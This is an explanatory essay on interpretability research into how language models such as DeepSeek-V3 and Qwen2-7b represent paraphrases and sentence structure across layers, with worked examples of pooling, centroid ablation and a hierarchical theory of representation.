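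This can be reconciled with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that the second half of a model mostly refines its prediction of the next token, because late layers can add information for the prediction without removing what earlier layers added. The neighbourhood similarity stays high as long as the new information doesn't dominate the distances between sentences.

The retrieval test provides more direct evidence that DeepSeek-V3 represents a sentence and its own paraphrase similarly. At the best layer, with averaged vectors, the correct paraphrase ranked in the top three for 85% of the 2,000 sentences. Acevedo and colleagues report similar results when the correct paraphrase had to rank first or in the top two.

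The researchers give the retrieval score only for the best layer and don't say which layer that is. The score therefore shows that paraphrases match well in at least one layer. The evidence that they match best in the middle layers comes from the neighbourhood similarity.

### Why averaging gives higher values than concatenation

The similarity of paraphrases is low in the early layers and high in the middle layers with both ways of pooling, but it is higher with averaging. According to Acevedo and colleagues, this is because averaging discards word order, which differs between paraphrases.

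A short calculation shows how this works. Take two sentences from the same set, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between their hidden states at the three positions. Let d be the average of these differences. The squared distance between the concatenated vectors is then

|d₁|² + |d₂|² + |d₃|² = 3|d|² + |d₁ − d|² + |d₂ − d|² + |d₃ − d|²

The term 3|d|² is three times the squared distance between the averaged vectors. The remaining terms measure how much the difference between the sentences varies from position to position. Concatenation includes them and averaging leaves them out. (Scaling the vectors to length 1 changes the exact values but not the principle.)

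Suppose, to simplify, that every sentence has two tokens and every hidden state is a single number. Sentence P has the values (4, 0) and sentence Q has (4, 1). The paraphrase of P has P's values in reverse order, (0, 4), and the paraphrase of Q has the same values as Q, (4, 1).

| Pooling | Distance between P and Q | Distance between their paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concatenation | 1 | 5 |

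With averaging, the two sentences are equally close in both sets, but with concatenation they are five times as far apart after paraphrasing, even though only the order of two values has changed. If this happens to many sentences, neighbours in one set are not neighbours in the other, and the neighbourhood similarity falls.

Averaging can remove only part of the effect of word order in a real model. Moving a word changes its hidden state because different words come before it. The experiment also keeps only the last three tokens, so a word that moves from the end to the beginning drops out of the average.

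The experiment with translations supports the explanation. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues found that, in the first layers, averaging more tokens matched English and Italian better than using the last token alone, but concatenating more tokens did not. This may be because a longer average is more likely to include both a word and its translation, wherever they appear.

Averaging the hidden states keeps only the part of the signal that stays constant from token to token, while concatenating them also keeps rapid changes between neighbouring tokens. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that the slowly varying part of the signal mainly encodes meaning and the rapidly varying part mainly encodes syntax. This would explain why averaging raises the similarity of paraphrases and lowers that of syntax twins. They have not yet tested this hypothesis by separating the hidden states into slow and fast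 components.

### Shuffling the pairs

A similarity score could be high because of the general shape of the two sets of vectors, regardless of which sentences are paired. To check this, Acevedo and colleagues shuffled the originals so that each was paired with the paraphrase of an unrelated sentence. After shuffling, the similarity was about 0 at every layer, for both averaged and concatenated vectors.

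This is what one would expect by chance. For unrelated sets of 2,000 sentences, the score should typically differ from 0 by only about 0.01, if the ranks of different sentences are roughly independent. In their translation study, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues ran the same check on English and Spanish sentences and also found no similarity at any layer, in either DeepSeek-V3 or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

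The peak in the middle layers disappears after shuffling, which shows that it depends on matching each sentence with its own paraphrase. Shuffling doesn't change the vectors, so their anisotropy and any outliers that survive clipping can't produce the peak on their own.

But shuffling breaks every connection between the two wordings, including any patterns in how ChatGPT changed each structure, so the control can't show which connection causes the peak.

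It is also only a check on high scores, so it doesn't help to interpret the fall at the last layer.

### The same pattern in a much smaller model

Acevedo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-7b, a model from Alibaba. The table compares Qwen2-7b with DeepSeek-V3, using retrieval results from Acevedo and colleagues and figures from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

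| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active per token | about 7 billion, all active |
| Layers | 61 | 28 |
| Entries per hidden state | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 7 trillion tokens |
| Correct paraphrase in the top three, best layer | 85% | 91% |

The similarity of paraphrases is highest in the inner layers of Qwen2-7b, as it is in DeepSeek-V3. Neither model has a deep dip after the peak, unlike Gemma3-12b, the third model in the comparison. Qwen2-7b has far fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and a single feed-forward part in each layer, so the pattern doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters or DeepSeek-V3's division of the feed-forward part into experts.

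Both models are decoder models trained to predict the next token, on text that includes large amounts of English and Chinese, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a general rule than agreement between more varied models would be. Gemma3-12b has a different curve, so such a rule would have exceptions.

The smaller model retrieved the correct paraphrase for roughly 120 more sentences. The researchers ran this test only once per model and give no margin of error, but with 2,000 sentences, the random choice of sentences should change each percentage by only about one point, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to sampling. The gap may still be specific to this kind of sentence or to the last three tokens. In the translation experiment, by contrast, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues found that similarity increased with model size across three Llama 3 models and was highest in DeepSeek-V3.

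### The limits of short, machine-written sentences

Acevedo and colleagues say that the limitations of the chatbots they used to obtain the sentences restricted them to about 2,000, each at most ten words long, and they call for tests with longer ones. A short sentence such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" gives a model little to work out. A longer sentence may have several clauses, and a pronoun near its end may refer to something near its beginning. The model might need more layers to combine all this, which could move or widen the peak.

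The translation experiment somewhat reduces this concern, because its much longer sentences were also most similar in the central layers. But translations differ from paraphrases in more than length, so they can't show exactly how the curve for English paraphrases would change.

The data set also covers only a small part of what people write. It has no questions or instructions, although people often give these to language models. Each sentence stands alone, with no earlier text to show who "he" is or which rules are meant. All the sentences in this test are in English, and a single chatbot wrote all the paraphrases. People might reword the same statements more variously, and their paraphrases might be less similar inside the model.

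Another limitation is that the sentences being compared as neighbours are so varied. If one is about rules, another about a traveller and a third about a letter, a rough idea of the topic may be enough to put them in a similar order in both sets. A model could therefore score fairly high without representing the difference between observing rules and breaking them. The retrieval test is stricter because it requires the correct paraphrase, but it also becomes easier when few of the other candidates are on the same topic. A harder test would add lexical distractors, which are sentences that share words with the original but differ in meaning.

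Because the experiment used only three tokens per sentence, low similarity in the early layers may also partly reflect which words happen to come at the end of each sentence.

Acevedo and colleagues measured what the hidden states of paraphrases have in common, but did not test whether this shared part affects which words DeepSeek-V3 generates next. One could test this by changing the shared part during generation and checking whether the continuation changes accordingly. The researchers expect that their centroids could steer a model towards or away from particular meanings in this way, but leave this to future work.

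## Why is similarity low in the early layers, and how does it rise?

In the DeepSeek-V3 experiment, the vectors for the pair about rules cover only the endings "observe the rules" and "followed with care", which have no words in common. Hidden states in the early layers mostly encode which tokens are present, so there is little reason to expect the two vectors to be similar there. The early-layer vectors also contain little information from the rest of each sentence, where the shared words are. Both causes could contribute to the low early similarity, but there is better evidence for the first.

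### Different tokens, different vectors

Before the first layer, a hidden state contains only the token and, in some designs, its position. The first layer seems to add less information from other tokens than one might expect. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 models and from Pythia, a family of open research models. Deleting the first layer made a model's predictions almost useless, while deleting most other layers did little damage. They infer that the first layer is more like an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. In the Pythia models, the feed-forward part of each layer runs alongside attention instead of after it. In the first layer it therefore receives only the current token, so what it adds to a token such as "rules" is the same in every sentence.

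Probes also suggest that early layers record wording. Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict a text's length in tokens and whether it contains particular words. Accuracy at detecting words fell sharply after the first few layers, and accuracy at predicting length declined in later layers.

Different words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase that replaces "big" with "large" may start out fairly close to the original. This helps less with "observe" and "followed", whose shared meaning depends on the word "rules".

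### How much does the three-token window matter?

Missing context may also lower the early scores. This is an inference from the method, since Acevedo and colleagues did not measure the effect separately. The first few layers may have added only a little context to the last three vectors, even though attention can draw on any earlier token within a single layer. Lad and colleagues found that early layers concentrate on the previous five tokens, but that is enough to reach the beginning of the sentence from "rules".

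A rough calculation shows how the window affects the starting point. Suppose that all embeddings have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between two averaged vectors then depends only on how many tokens they share:

| Tokens averaged | Original | Paraphrase | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | observe the rules | followed with care | none | 0 |
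| Last six | We must carefully observe the rules | rules must be followed with care | rules, must | 0.33 |
| All | We must carefully observe the rules | The rules must be followed with care | the, rules, must | 0.46 |

(The last value drops to 0.31 if the model has separate tokens for "The" and "the", as many do.)

The short window seems to have a small effect at most on early similarity. If it were the main reason for the low start, doubling it should raise early similarity noticeably. Acevedo and colleagues repeated their paraphrase experiments with six tokens, using only the sentences that were long enough, and report "essentially the same results". They give no separate figures for the early layers, so a moderate change there remains possible.

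Work on translations also suggests that a longer window would not remove the low start. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all the tokens of each sentence and still found the greatest similarity in the middle layers. But a sentence and its translation share few tokens, so their similarity could start low with any window. The result may not apply to paraphrases in one language, which usually share more tokens.

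A direct test would average over whole sentences for the same 2,000 pairs and compare the two curves. If the window matters, whole-sentence averaging should raise similarity more in the early layers than in the middle ones, where the last tokens already contain information from the rest of the sentence. Higher similarity in the early layers would not show that they represent meaning, though, because without position information, averaged embeddings are identical for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The test would therefore need lexical distractors with the same word overlap as the paraphrases, to show how much of the early similarity comes from shared words.

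In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much context builds up in a single token. They trained a small network to translate the last token's hidden state into input for a second language model, which was used to reconstruct the original text. With hidden states from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered about half of the words in 16-token passages. Performance collapsed when they trained the network on hidden states paired with unrelated texts, so the second model was not just generating plausible sentences.

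The tests covered six layers of this 32-layer model, ranging from layer 5 to layer 30. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15, which is consistent with the last token still gathering context at layer 5. But low recovery can also mean that the information is present in a form harder to decode. The best layer also varies between models. In Gemma-7B, it was layer 26, close to the output.

### Joining tokens into larger units

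For similarity to rise, the model has to replace differences between tokens with information the two sentences share. Lad and colleagues divide a model's work into four stages, and the first two are relevant to this rise. In the first, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into units such as words and names. In the second, feature engineering, it uses the context to work out properties of these units. The other two stages turn the result into a prediction.

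Suppose a model splits "newcomers" into "new" and "comers", and a paraphrase uses "recent arrivals" instead. The vector for "comers" has no obvious connection with "arrivals" until the model has combined it with "new", so that it can represent people who have just arrived.

Lad and colleagues looked for attention heads that do this. They compared 16-token texts that ended in a four-token word with 16-token texts whose last four tokens did not form a word. In an early layer of Pythia 2.8B, they found a head that moves information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one. The last piece attended most to the first piece, a pattern that was absent in the other texts.

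In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to find where Llama2-7B joins the pieces of English words, and located this step in layer 1. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which components affect the result. Attention first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, through the pieces in between if necessary. The feed-forward part then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding. A probe on early-layer values detected whether the joining had succeeded, scoring 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

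This can explain only a small part of the rise for the DeepSeek-V3 sentences, because most of their words are common enough to be single tokens. The model would also have to combine whole words into phrases, such as "with care", or "show off" in another sentence from the set, "We will show off the new invention". Lad and colleagues cite evidence that models join first and last names and that some neurons respond to particular sequences of words, but they did not test ordinary phrases like these.

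The feature engineering stage is more relevant to the pair about rules, since the model has to use context to work out which sense of "followed" is meant. Most of the evidence for this stage comes from earlier research. For example, probes for places and dates improve smoothly through the early and middle layers, and interventions that change the sentiment of a text work best in those layers.

Lad and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states of every layer, as if each were the last, and compared the resulting predictions with the final one. In the layers that they assign to feature engineering, the predictions hardly moved towards the final one, so most of what these layers do is not yet choosing the next token.

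The deletion experiments also help to explain why the similarity of paraphrases rises gradually. Removing one middle layer usually changed the output little, and swapping two neighbouring layers changed it even less. This is to be expected if many layers each contribute a little to turning wording into meaning and can partly replace one another, but it would be surprising if one particular layer did the conversion.

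The stages are still a hypothesis, even in the version published in 2025. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token. They studied models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has, and did not compare paraphrases.

### A peak in the number of dimensions

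Cheng and colleagues used a different method and found a change at about the same depth. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe a cloud of vectors locally. For example, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when it is rolled up in three-dimensional space.

One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. If points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To include twice as many neighbours, one has to increase the distance by a factor of

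2^(1/d)

This ratio is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty, so an observed ratio closer to 1 indicates a higher dimension. Cheng and colleagues used a refined version of this method and checked that the estimates were stable for neighbourhoods of different sizes.

The study covered five models with 32 layers each: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. The texts were 20-word sequences from books, Wikipedia and a broad collection of other writing, and each sequence was represented by the hidden state of its last token. These hidden states have 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between about layers 17 and 23. All five models had a second peak towards the last layer, which was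 smaller than the first except in OLMo.

Two comparisons connect the main peak with language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and sense, the dimension stayed low in every layer. They also measured Pythia at different points in its training. The peak was absent at first and grew as the model learned, so the architecture alone does not produce it. (The part of the vectors that reflects meaning also grows during Pythia's training, mainly in the central layers.)

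Cheng and colleagues then used the Information Imbalance to compare each layer with the first. Texts that were nearest neighbours around the peak were often far apart in the first layer. Paraphrases need this change in neighbours, because sentences grouped by wording have to separate before sentences can be grouped by meaning. Some of the change is unavoidable, however, because the last token's vector in the first layers mostly reflects that token, so almost any use of context will rearrange the neighbours.

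As information about length and individual words declined, probes for three other properties became more accurate. They detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a word did not fit the sentence, and whether two clauses were in an implausible order. All three generally reached or came close to their highest accuracy during the peak, then stayed fairly level. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments did the same.

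OPT is a useful check because its peak comes so late. Its probes for length also stayed accurate into later layers, and its probes for grammar and sense reached their maximum later. These changes therefore seem to occur together, regardless of layer number. If they also drive the convergence of paraphrases, similarity should rise later in OPT than in the other four models. Cheng and colleagues did not measure this.

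Models that reached the peak earlier also tended to predict text better. Across only 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the layer where the peak begins and the prediction error was 0.65. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an early analysis leaves more layers for refining the prediction.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested how well the hidden states of each layer predicted brain scans of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcasts. In Pythia-6.9B, layer 13 predicted the scans best and also had the highest intrinsic dimension. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted them best, and the error in predicting the next token from the hidden states began to fall steeply at the same layer. Cheng and Antonello therefore distinguish an early phase that composes a representation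 of the text from a later phase that uses it for prediction. As training continued, the first phase took up fewer layers.

### Does grammar come before meaning?

The rise seems to follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, which works out a sentence's grammar before its meaning. Early evidence for this order came from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in missing words and, unlike a decoder model, can use the words on both sides of a gap.

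*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) tested BERT with a set of probes for grammar and meaning. It measured how much weight each probe learned to give to each layer, and how much the probe's accuracy improved as further layers became available. On average, information about grammar was available at lower layers than information about meaning. The order could be reversed in individual sentences, where BERT sometimes used information about who did what to whom to determine a word's part of speech.

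Other researchers soon questioned parts of this account. *BERTnesia* (2020) notes that studies disagreed on where BERT represents meaning, with some finding it spread evenly over the layers and others finding it in the last one. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained probes for grammar on normal sentences and tested them on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse on the nonsense, which suggests that they had partly relied on the words' meaning. If a probe for grammar also uses meaning, the layer where it succeeds can't show whether grammar or meaning came first.

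Later work on decoder models supports a weaker version of the traditional order. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, probes for word order and for sense levelled off during the same phase. Zhao and colleagues recovered both sentence structure and overall meaning best at about layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, although the names of people and things were easiest to recover at layer 15. Acevedo and colleagues found high similarity between syntax twins from the first layers to the last, and say their results only partly confirm the traditional order. Grammatical structure is therefore available early, but meaning does not replace it, and the vectors in the middle layers reflect both.

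### A theory of the transition

These experiments don't explain why similarity depends on depth. In October 2026, Doshi and colleagues proposed an explanation for the case of translations. They assume that a sentence has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom, and that two languages share the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols further down.

A test of this idea uses pairs of artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which expands into two symbols, and each of those expands into two more. Four rounds of expansion form a tree that ends in 16 tokens. Each symbol can expand in four ways. The two sentences in a translation pair share the upper levels of the tree, but each language expands the lower levels by its own rules.

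For such languages, the best possible way to predict the next token is known exactly. It is a procedure called belief propagation, which works in two directions. The model first infers the lowest hidden symbols from the tokens, then uses these to infer the symbols above them, and so on up. It then works back down to the next token. Doshi and colleagues assume that each layer carries out one step and keeps the earlier results. On the way up, the hidden state after layer k is then

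hₖ = (u₁, u₂, …, uₖ)

where u₁ contains the inferences about the lowest hidden level, u₂ those about the level above it, and so on.

Similarity starts to rise at the layer that reaches the first shared level. Suppose that two languages differ in their tokens and in the symbols just above them, but share everything higher up. After layer 1, the hidden state contains only inferences about language-specific symbols. Layer 2 adds the first shared part, which makes up half of the hidden state if all parts are the same size. After layer 3, two thirds of the hidden state is shared. Similarity rises gradually, even though the boundary between language-specific and shared symbols is sharp, because the language-specific parts remain in the hidden state. The model needs them later to produce words in the right language.

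Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers on these languages. Similarity between translations was low near the input, highest in the middle and lower again near the output, much as the theory predicts. The peak was lower when more of the levels were specific to each language. Models trained on little data showed hardly any similarity in any layer. According to the theory, this is because a model learns the rules from the bottom up, and translations can't look alike until it reaches the first shared level.

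If old, language-specific information masks the shared content, as the theory holds, then removing what a layer has merely carried over should increase similarity in real models. Doshi and colleagues tested this new prediction by fitting a linear formula that predicts each hidden state from the one before it, and keeping only the part it could not predict. In most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this remainder was more similar between English and Romanian, and between English and Polish, than the full hidden states were. The result fits the way information added to the residual stream persists in later layers.

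When the training data contained no sentences that mixed the two languages, similarity could peak just before the last layer rather than in the middle. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut that lets the model skip the step-by-step descent but works only if every sentence has a tree of the same shape. When they varied the shape of the trees, as in natural language, similarity again peaked at an intermediate depth.

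The theory extends naturally to paraphrases, although the experiments did not test them. Since each symbol can expand in several ways, two sentences in the same language can share an upper tree but consist of different tokens. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" would then be two expansions of the same content. Real paraphrases fit this scheme less neatly, because a change from active to passive also alters the structure above the words. In the artificial languages, a translation pair also shares both the shape of its upper tree and the symbols in it, so the theory cannot separate similarity of meaning from similarity of structure.

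## Is what paraphrases share meaning or sentence structure?

In the DeepSeek-V3 experiment, ChatGPT may have reworded sentences from one template in similar ways, so their paraphrases could stay neighbours because of structure alone. To find out how much structure contributes, Acevedo and colleagues compared sentences that share structure but not meaning. They also removed structure or meaning from the vectors and measured the similarity again.

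### Same structure, unrelated meaning

A syntax twin has the same parts of speech as the original sentence but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and the twin of "He wrote a long letter yesterday" is "I met a famous person once". Gemini wrote a quarter of the twins and ChatGPT wrote the rest, with instructions to make them very different from the originals in meaning and vocabulary.

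Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech can differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", they describe the twist. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every template by hand and found that each template usually had only one structure.

The neighbourhood similarity between originals and twins is above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 when the researchers concatenate the last six tokens, and above 0.4 when they average them. It varies little with depth, and the curves for Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b look much the same. The similarity between paraphrases, however, starts low and peaks in the middle layers. A constant contribution from shared structure could raise the whole curve for paraphrases, but it could not produce the peak.

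With about 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means that a nearest neighbour in one set ranks 300th on average in the other. If the model sorted sentences purely by template, the average rank would be about 11 and the score 0.99. So structure strongly influences which sentences are neighbours, but it is far from the only influence.

The high score in the first layers doesn't require the model to analyze grammar. Twins have articles, verbs and nouns in the same positions, and token embeddings already reflect parts of speech to some extent. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found this for Pythia-12B in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. The early similarity of twins may therefore show only that the model represents word classes and their order, without representing which noun is the subject of which verb.

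### Building centroids for structure and meaning

Removing a property from a vector requires knowing which direction represents it. Acevedo and colleagues estimated this direction with a centroid, the average of the vectors of sentences that share the property. Averaging should preserve what the sentences have in common and largely cancel out their differences. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, had already used such averages to isolate structure in GPT-2.

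The syntactic centroid of "We must carefully observe the rules" is the average of the representations of its syntax twins, which include "We can barely see the stars", "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers". Acevedo and colleagues built the originals' centroids from the twins and the twins' centroids from the originals. If a sentence's centroid had included its potential neighbours, removing the centroid would have pushed the sentence away from them simply because they were part of the average.

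The semantic centroid is the average of six translations, into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. For the sentence about rules, these include "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" and "Wir müssen die Regeln sorgfältig beachten". The average excludes both the English original and its paraphrase. Six languages seem to be enough, since the results changed little between four and six.

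A semantic centroid may still contain some structure, because the researchers asked for faithful translations. The Spanish sentence above, for example, follows the English almost word for word. But the overlap seems small, since the cosine between a sentence's two centroids was only about 0.1 after the researchers subtracted the average of all the original sentences. A more important limitation is that translations share a topic as well as a claim, so the semantic centroid can't separate the topic from the claim.

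### Removing one direction from a vector

Projection ablation removes from a vector the part that lies along a chosen direction. For a sentence vector X and a centroid C, the result is

X′ = X − (X·C / |C|²) C

where X·C is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |C| is the length of C.

For example, let X be (3, 4) and C be (2, 1). Then X·C is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and |C|² is 2² + 1² = 5, so the formula subtracts (10/5) × (2, 1) = (4, 2). This leaves X′ = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to C, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0. Only the direction of the centroid matters, so a centroid of (4, 2) would give the same result.

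Subtracting the centroid itself would be simpler than projection ablation, but it can make dissimilar vectors similar. Suppose a sentence has the vector (1, 0, 0), its paraphrase has (0, 1, 0) and their semantic centroid is (0, 0, 3). Projection ablation leaves both sentence vectors unchanged because they are perpendicular to the centroid. Subtraction turns them into (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.9. Acevedo and colleagues observed this kind of effect in DeepSeek-V3 when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of both an English sentence and its paraphrase.

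### What happens when structure or meaning is removed

Two kinds of sentence pair and two kinds of centroid give four possible ablations. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues repeated each ablation with the centroids of other, randomly chosen sentences or templates.

| Pairs compared | Centroid removed | Effect on similarity | Effect of a random centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax twins | Syntactic | Large fall | Smaller fall, except in the middle layers with concatenation |
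| Paraphrases | Semantic | Large fall, mainly in the central layers | Smaller fall |
| Syntax twins | Semantic | Little change | About the same |
| Paraphrases | Syntactic | Moderate fall, mainly in the central layers | Smaller fall |

The best evidence that the peak reflects meaning is that paraphrases become much less similar when their semantic centroids are removed. This drop occurs in the layers where the peak is, and it depends on using translations of the right sentence. It is also evidence against the objection that paraphrases are similar because they share words. The translations share few tokens with the English sentences, so their average should contain little information about particular English words. But some similarity remains after the removal, and shared words could contribute to it.

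Removing the semantic centroid hardly changes the similarity of syntax twins, as expected for sentences with no meaning in common. But the result does show that removing much of what paraphrases share doesn't damage the representation of structure.

Removing the syntactic centroids from the originals makes them less similar to their paraphrases, but the similarity stays well above chance and falls much less than when the semantic centroids are removed. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing structure may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. In "The dog bit the man", the order of the nouns determines who was bitten.

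However, the two ablations of paraphrases differ slightly. Acevedo and colleagues removed the semantic centroid from both the original and its paraphrase, but they describe removing the syntactic centroid only from the original. The paraphrase has a different structure, so the original's syntactic centroid would not fit it. Changing only one of the two sets could lower the neighbourhood similarity even if structure and meaning were completely separate.

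In the controls, removing any centroid had some effect, possibly because every centroid contains features that most of the sentences share, such as being a short statement. For syntax twins with concatenated tokens, removing random centroids had a particularly strong effect in the middle layers, which the researchers could not explain. In those layers, this ablation is therefore weaker evidence that the syntactic centroid captures the structure of a particular template.

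### Identifying templates and paraphrases

Acevedo and colleagues also tested how the ablations affect two practical tasks. For structure, they trained a linear classifier on the syntax twins to identify which of the 96 templates a sentence has. They tested it on the originals, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences. For meaning, they used the retrieval test, which measures how often the correct paraphrase is among the three closest to a sentence. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best layer.

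| Centroid removed | Template, DeepSeek-V3 | Template, Qwen2-7b | Template, Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase, DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase, Qwen2-7b | Paraphrase, Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Random semantic | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
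| Random syntactic | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Removing the syntactic centroid lowers the classifier's accuracy to 0.01 in Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, about the same as picking one of the 96 templates at random. The vectors may still contain some information about structure, though. The researchers trained the classifier on intact vectors, and a new one trained on ablated vectors might find other traces of the template.

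Removing the semantic centroid has a smaller effect on retrieval. In DeepSeek-V3, retrieval still finds the paraphrase for about 1,300 of the 2,000 sentences, compared with about three by chance. Most of the information that identifies a paraphrase therefore remains. This information could be meaning that the average of six translations doesn't capture, or the English words that the two sentences share.

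The table can't show where in the model these effects are largest, because the best layer may differ from row to row. The researchers also ran each test only once, so small differences, such as 0.91 versus 0.92, mean little.

### Why removing structure helps retrieval but lowers neighbourhood similarity

Removing the syntactic centroid improves retrieval, from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12b, but lowers neighbourhood similarity. The two measures can move in opposite directions because retrieval compares an original directly with the paraphrases, while neighbourhood similarity compares how the originals relate to each other with how the paraphrases relate to each other.

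Suppose each vector has two entries, one for meaning and one for structure, and the structure entry is 2 for an active sentence and −2 for a passive one. Suppose also that ChatGPT paraphrases every active sentence as a passive one, and vice versa.

| Sentence | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| B | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| C | (1, −2) | (1, 2) |
| D | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |

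Before any removal, A and B are nearest neighbours in both sets, and so are C and D. The neighbourhoods match perfectly, but only because sentences with the same structure stay together. Retrieval fails every time. For example, original A is at a distance of 4 from its own paraphrase but only 1 from the paraphrase of C, which, like A, is active.

If we set the structure entry of the originals to 0, every original becomes closest to its own paraphrase, so retrieval always succeeds. But the nearest neighbour of A among the originals is now C, which is closer in meaning, while among the paraphrases it is still B. No sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both sets any more. Removing structure from the paraphrases too would make the neighbourhoods match perfectly again, this time because of meaning.

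Sentence structure separates a sentence from its own paraphrase, so removing it makes the correct paraphrase easier to find. But structure may also help to preserve neighbourhoods, if ChatGPT reworded sentences from the same template in similar ways. Part of the neighbourhood similarity of paraphrases would then come from structure. One could test this by building a syntactic centroid for each paraphrase from other sentences with the same structure, then removing structure from both the original sentences and their paraphrases.

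### How much of a sentence vector do the centroids explain?

The share of a vector's squared length that lies along a centroid is

(X·C)² / (|X|² |C|²)

In the earlier example with X = (3, 4) and C = (2, 1), this is 100 / (25 × 5) = 0.8, so the centroid accounts for 80% of the squared length.

Before calculating the shares for real sentences, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the average of all the originals from the sentence vectors and the centroids. They also removed from each syntactic centroid the part that lies along the semantic centroid, to avoid counting any overlap twice. In DeepSeek-V3, the structural share is larger than the semantic share in the first layers but smaller in the central layers. Averaging the tokens increases the semantic share and concatenating them increases the structural share, as expected from the similarity scores.

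Together, the two centroids explain at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. This is a lot for two directions, since a random direction in a space of 7,168 dimensions would explain about 0.014% on average. As for the remaining 60% or more, Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably captures only part of structure and meaning, and that the vectors may also contain a lot of information that isn't strictly linguistic. The share of squared length also doesn't measure how much information a component carries, and a short component can still affect what the model does.

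The method may exaggerate how much the semantic share depends on depth. The researchers subtracted the average of the English originals from the semantic centroids, which come from translations into other languages. Any constant difference between those languages and English therefore stays in the centroids and turns them away from the English sentences. If this difference is largest in the early and late layers, it lowers the semantic share most there. Subtracting the average of the translations instead would avoid the problem.

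### Learning the directions instead of averaging

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used a different method to separate structure from meaning. They trained a linear map that rearranges a sentence vector into three blocks of entries, one for meaning, one for structure and one for everything else. They trained it on 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same structure but different words. The training objective was to bring paraphrases together in the meaning block and sentences with the same structure together in the structure block.

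They tested the map on 627 other sentences in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, again by retrieval. They measured how specialised a block is by subtracting the other block's retrieval accuracy from its own, then dividing the result by its own accuracy. A score of 0 means that the block has no advantage, and a score of 1 means that the other block never succeeds. The table gives the results for one model when only the closest sentence counted.

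| Type of map | Structure block | Meaning block |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts existing entries into blocks | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotates the vector first | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any invertible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

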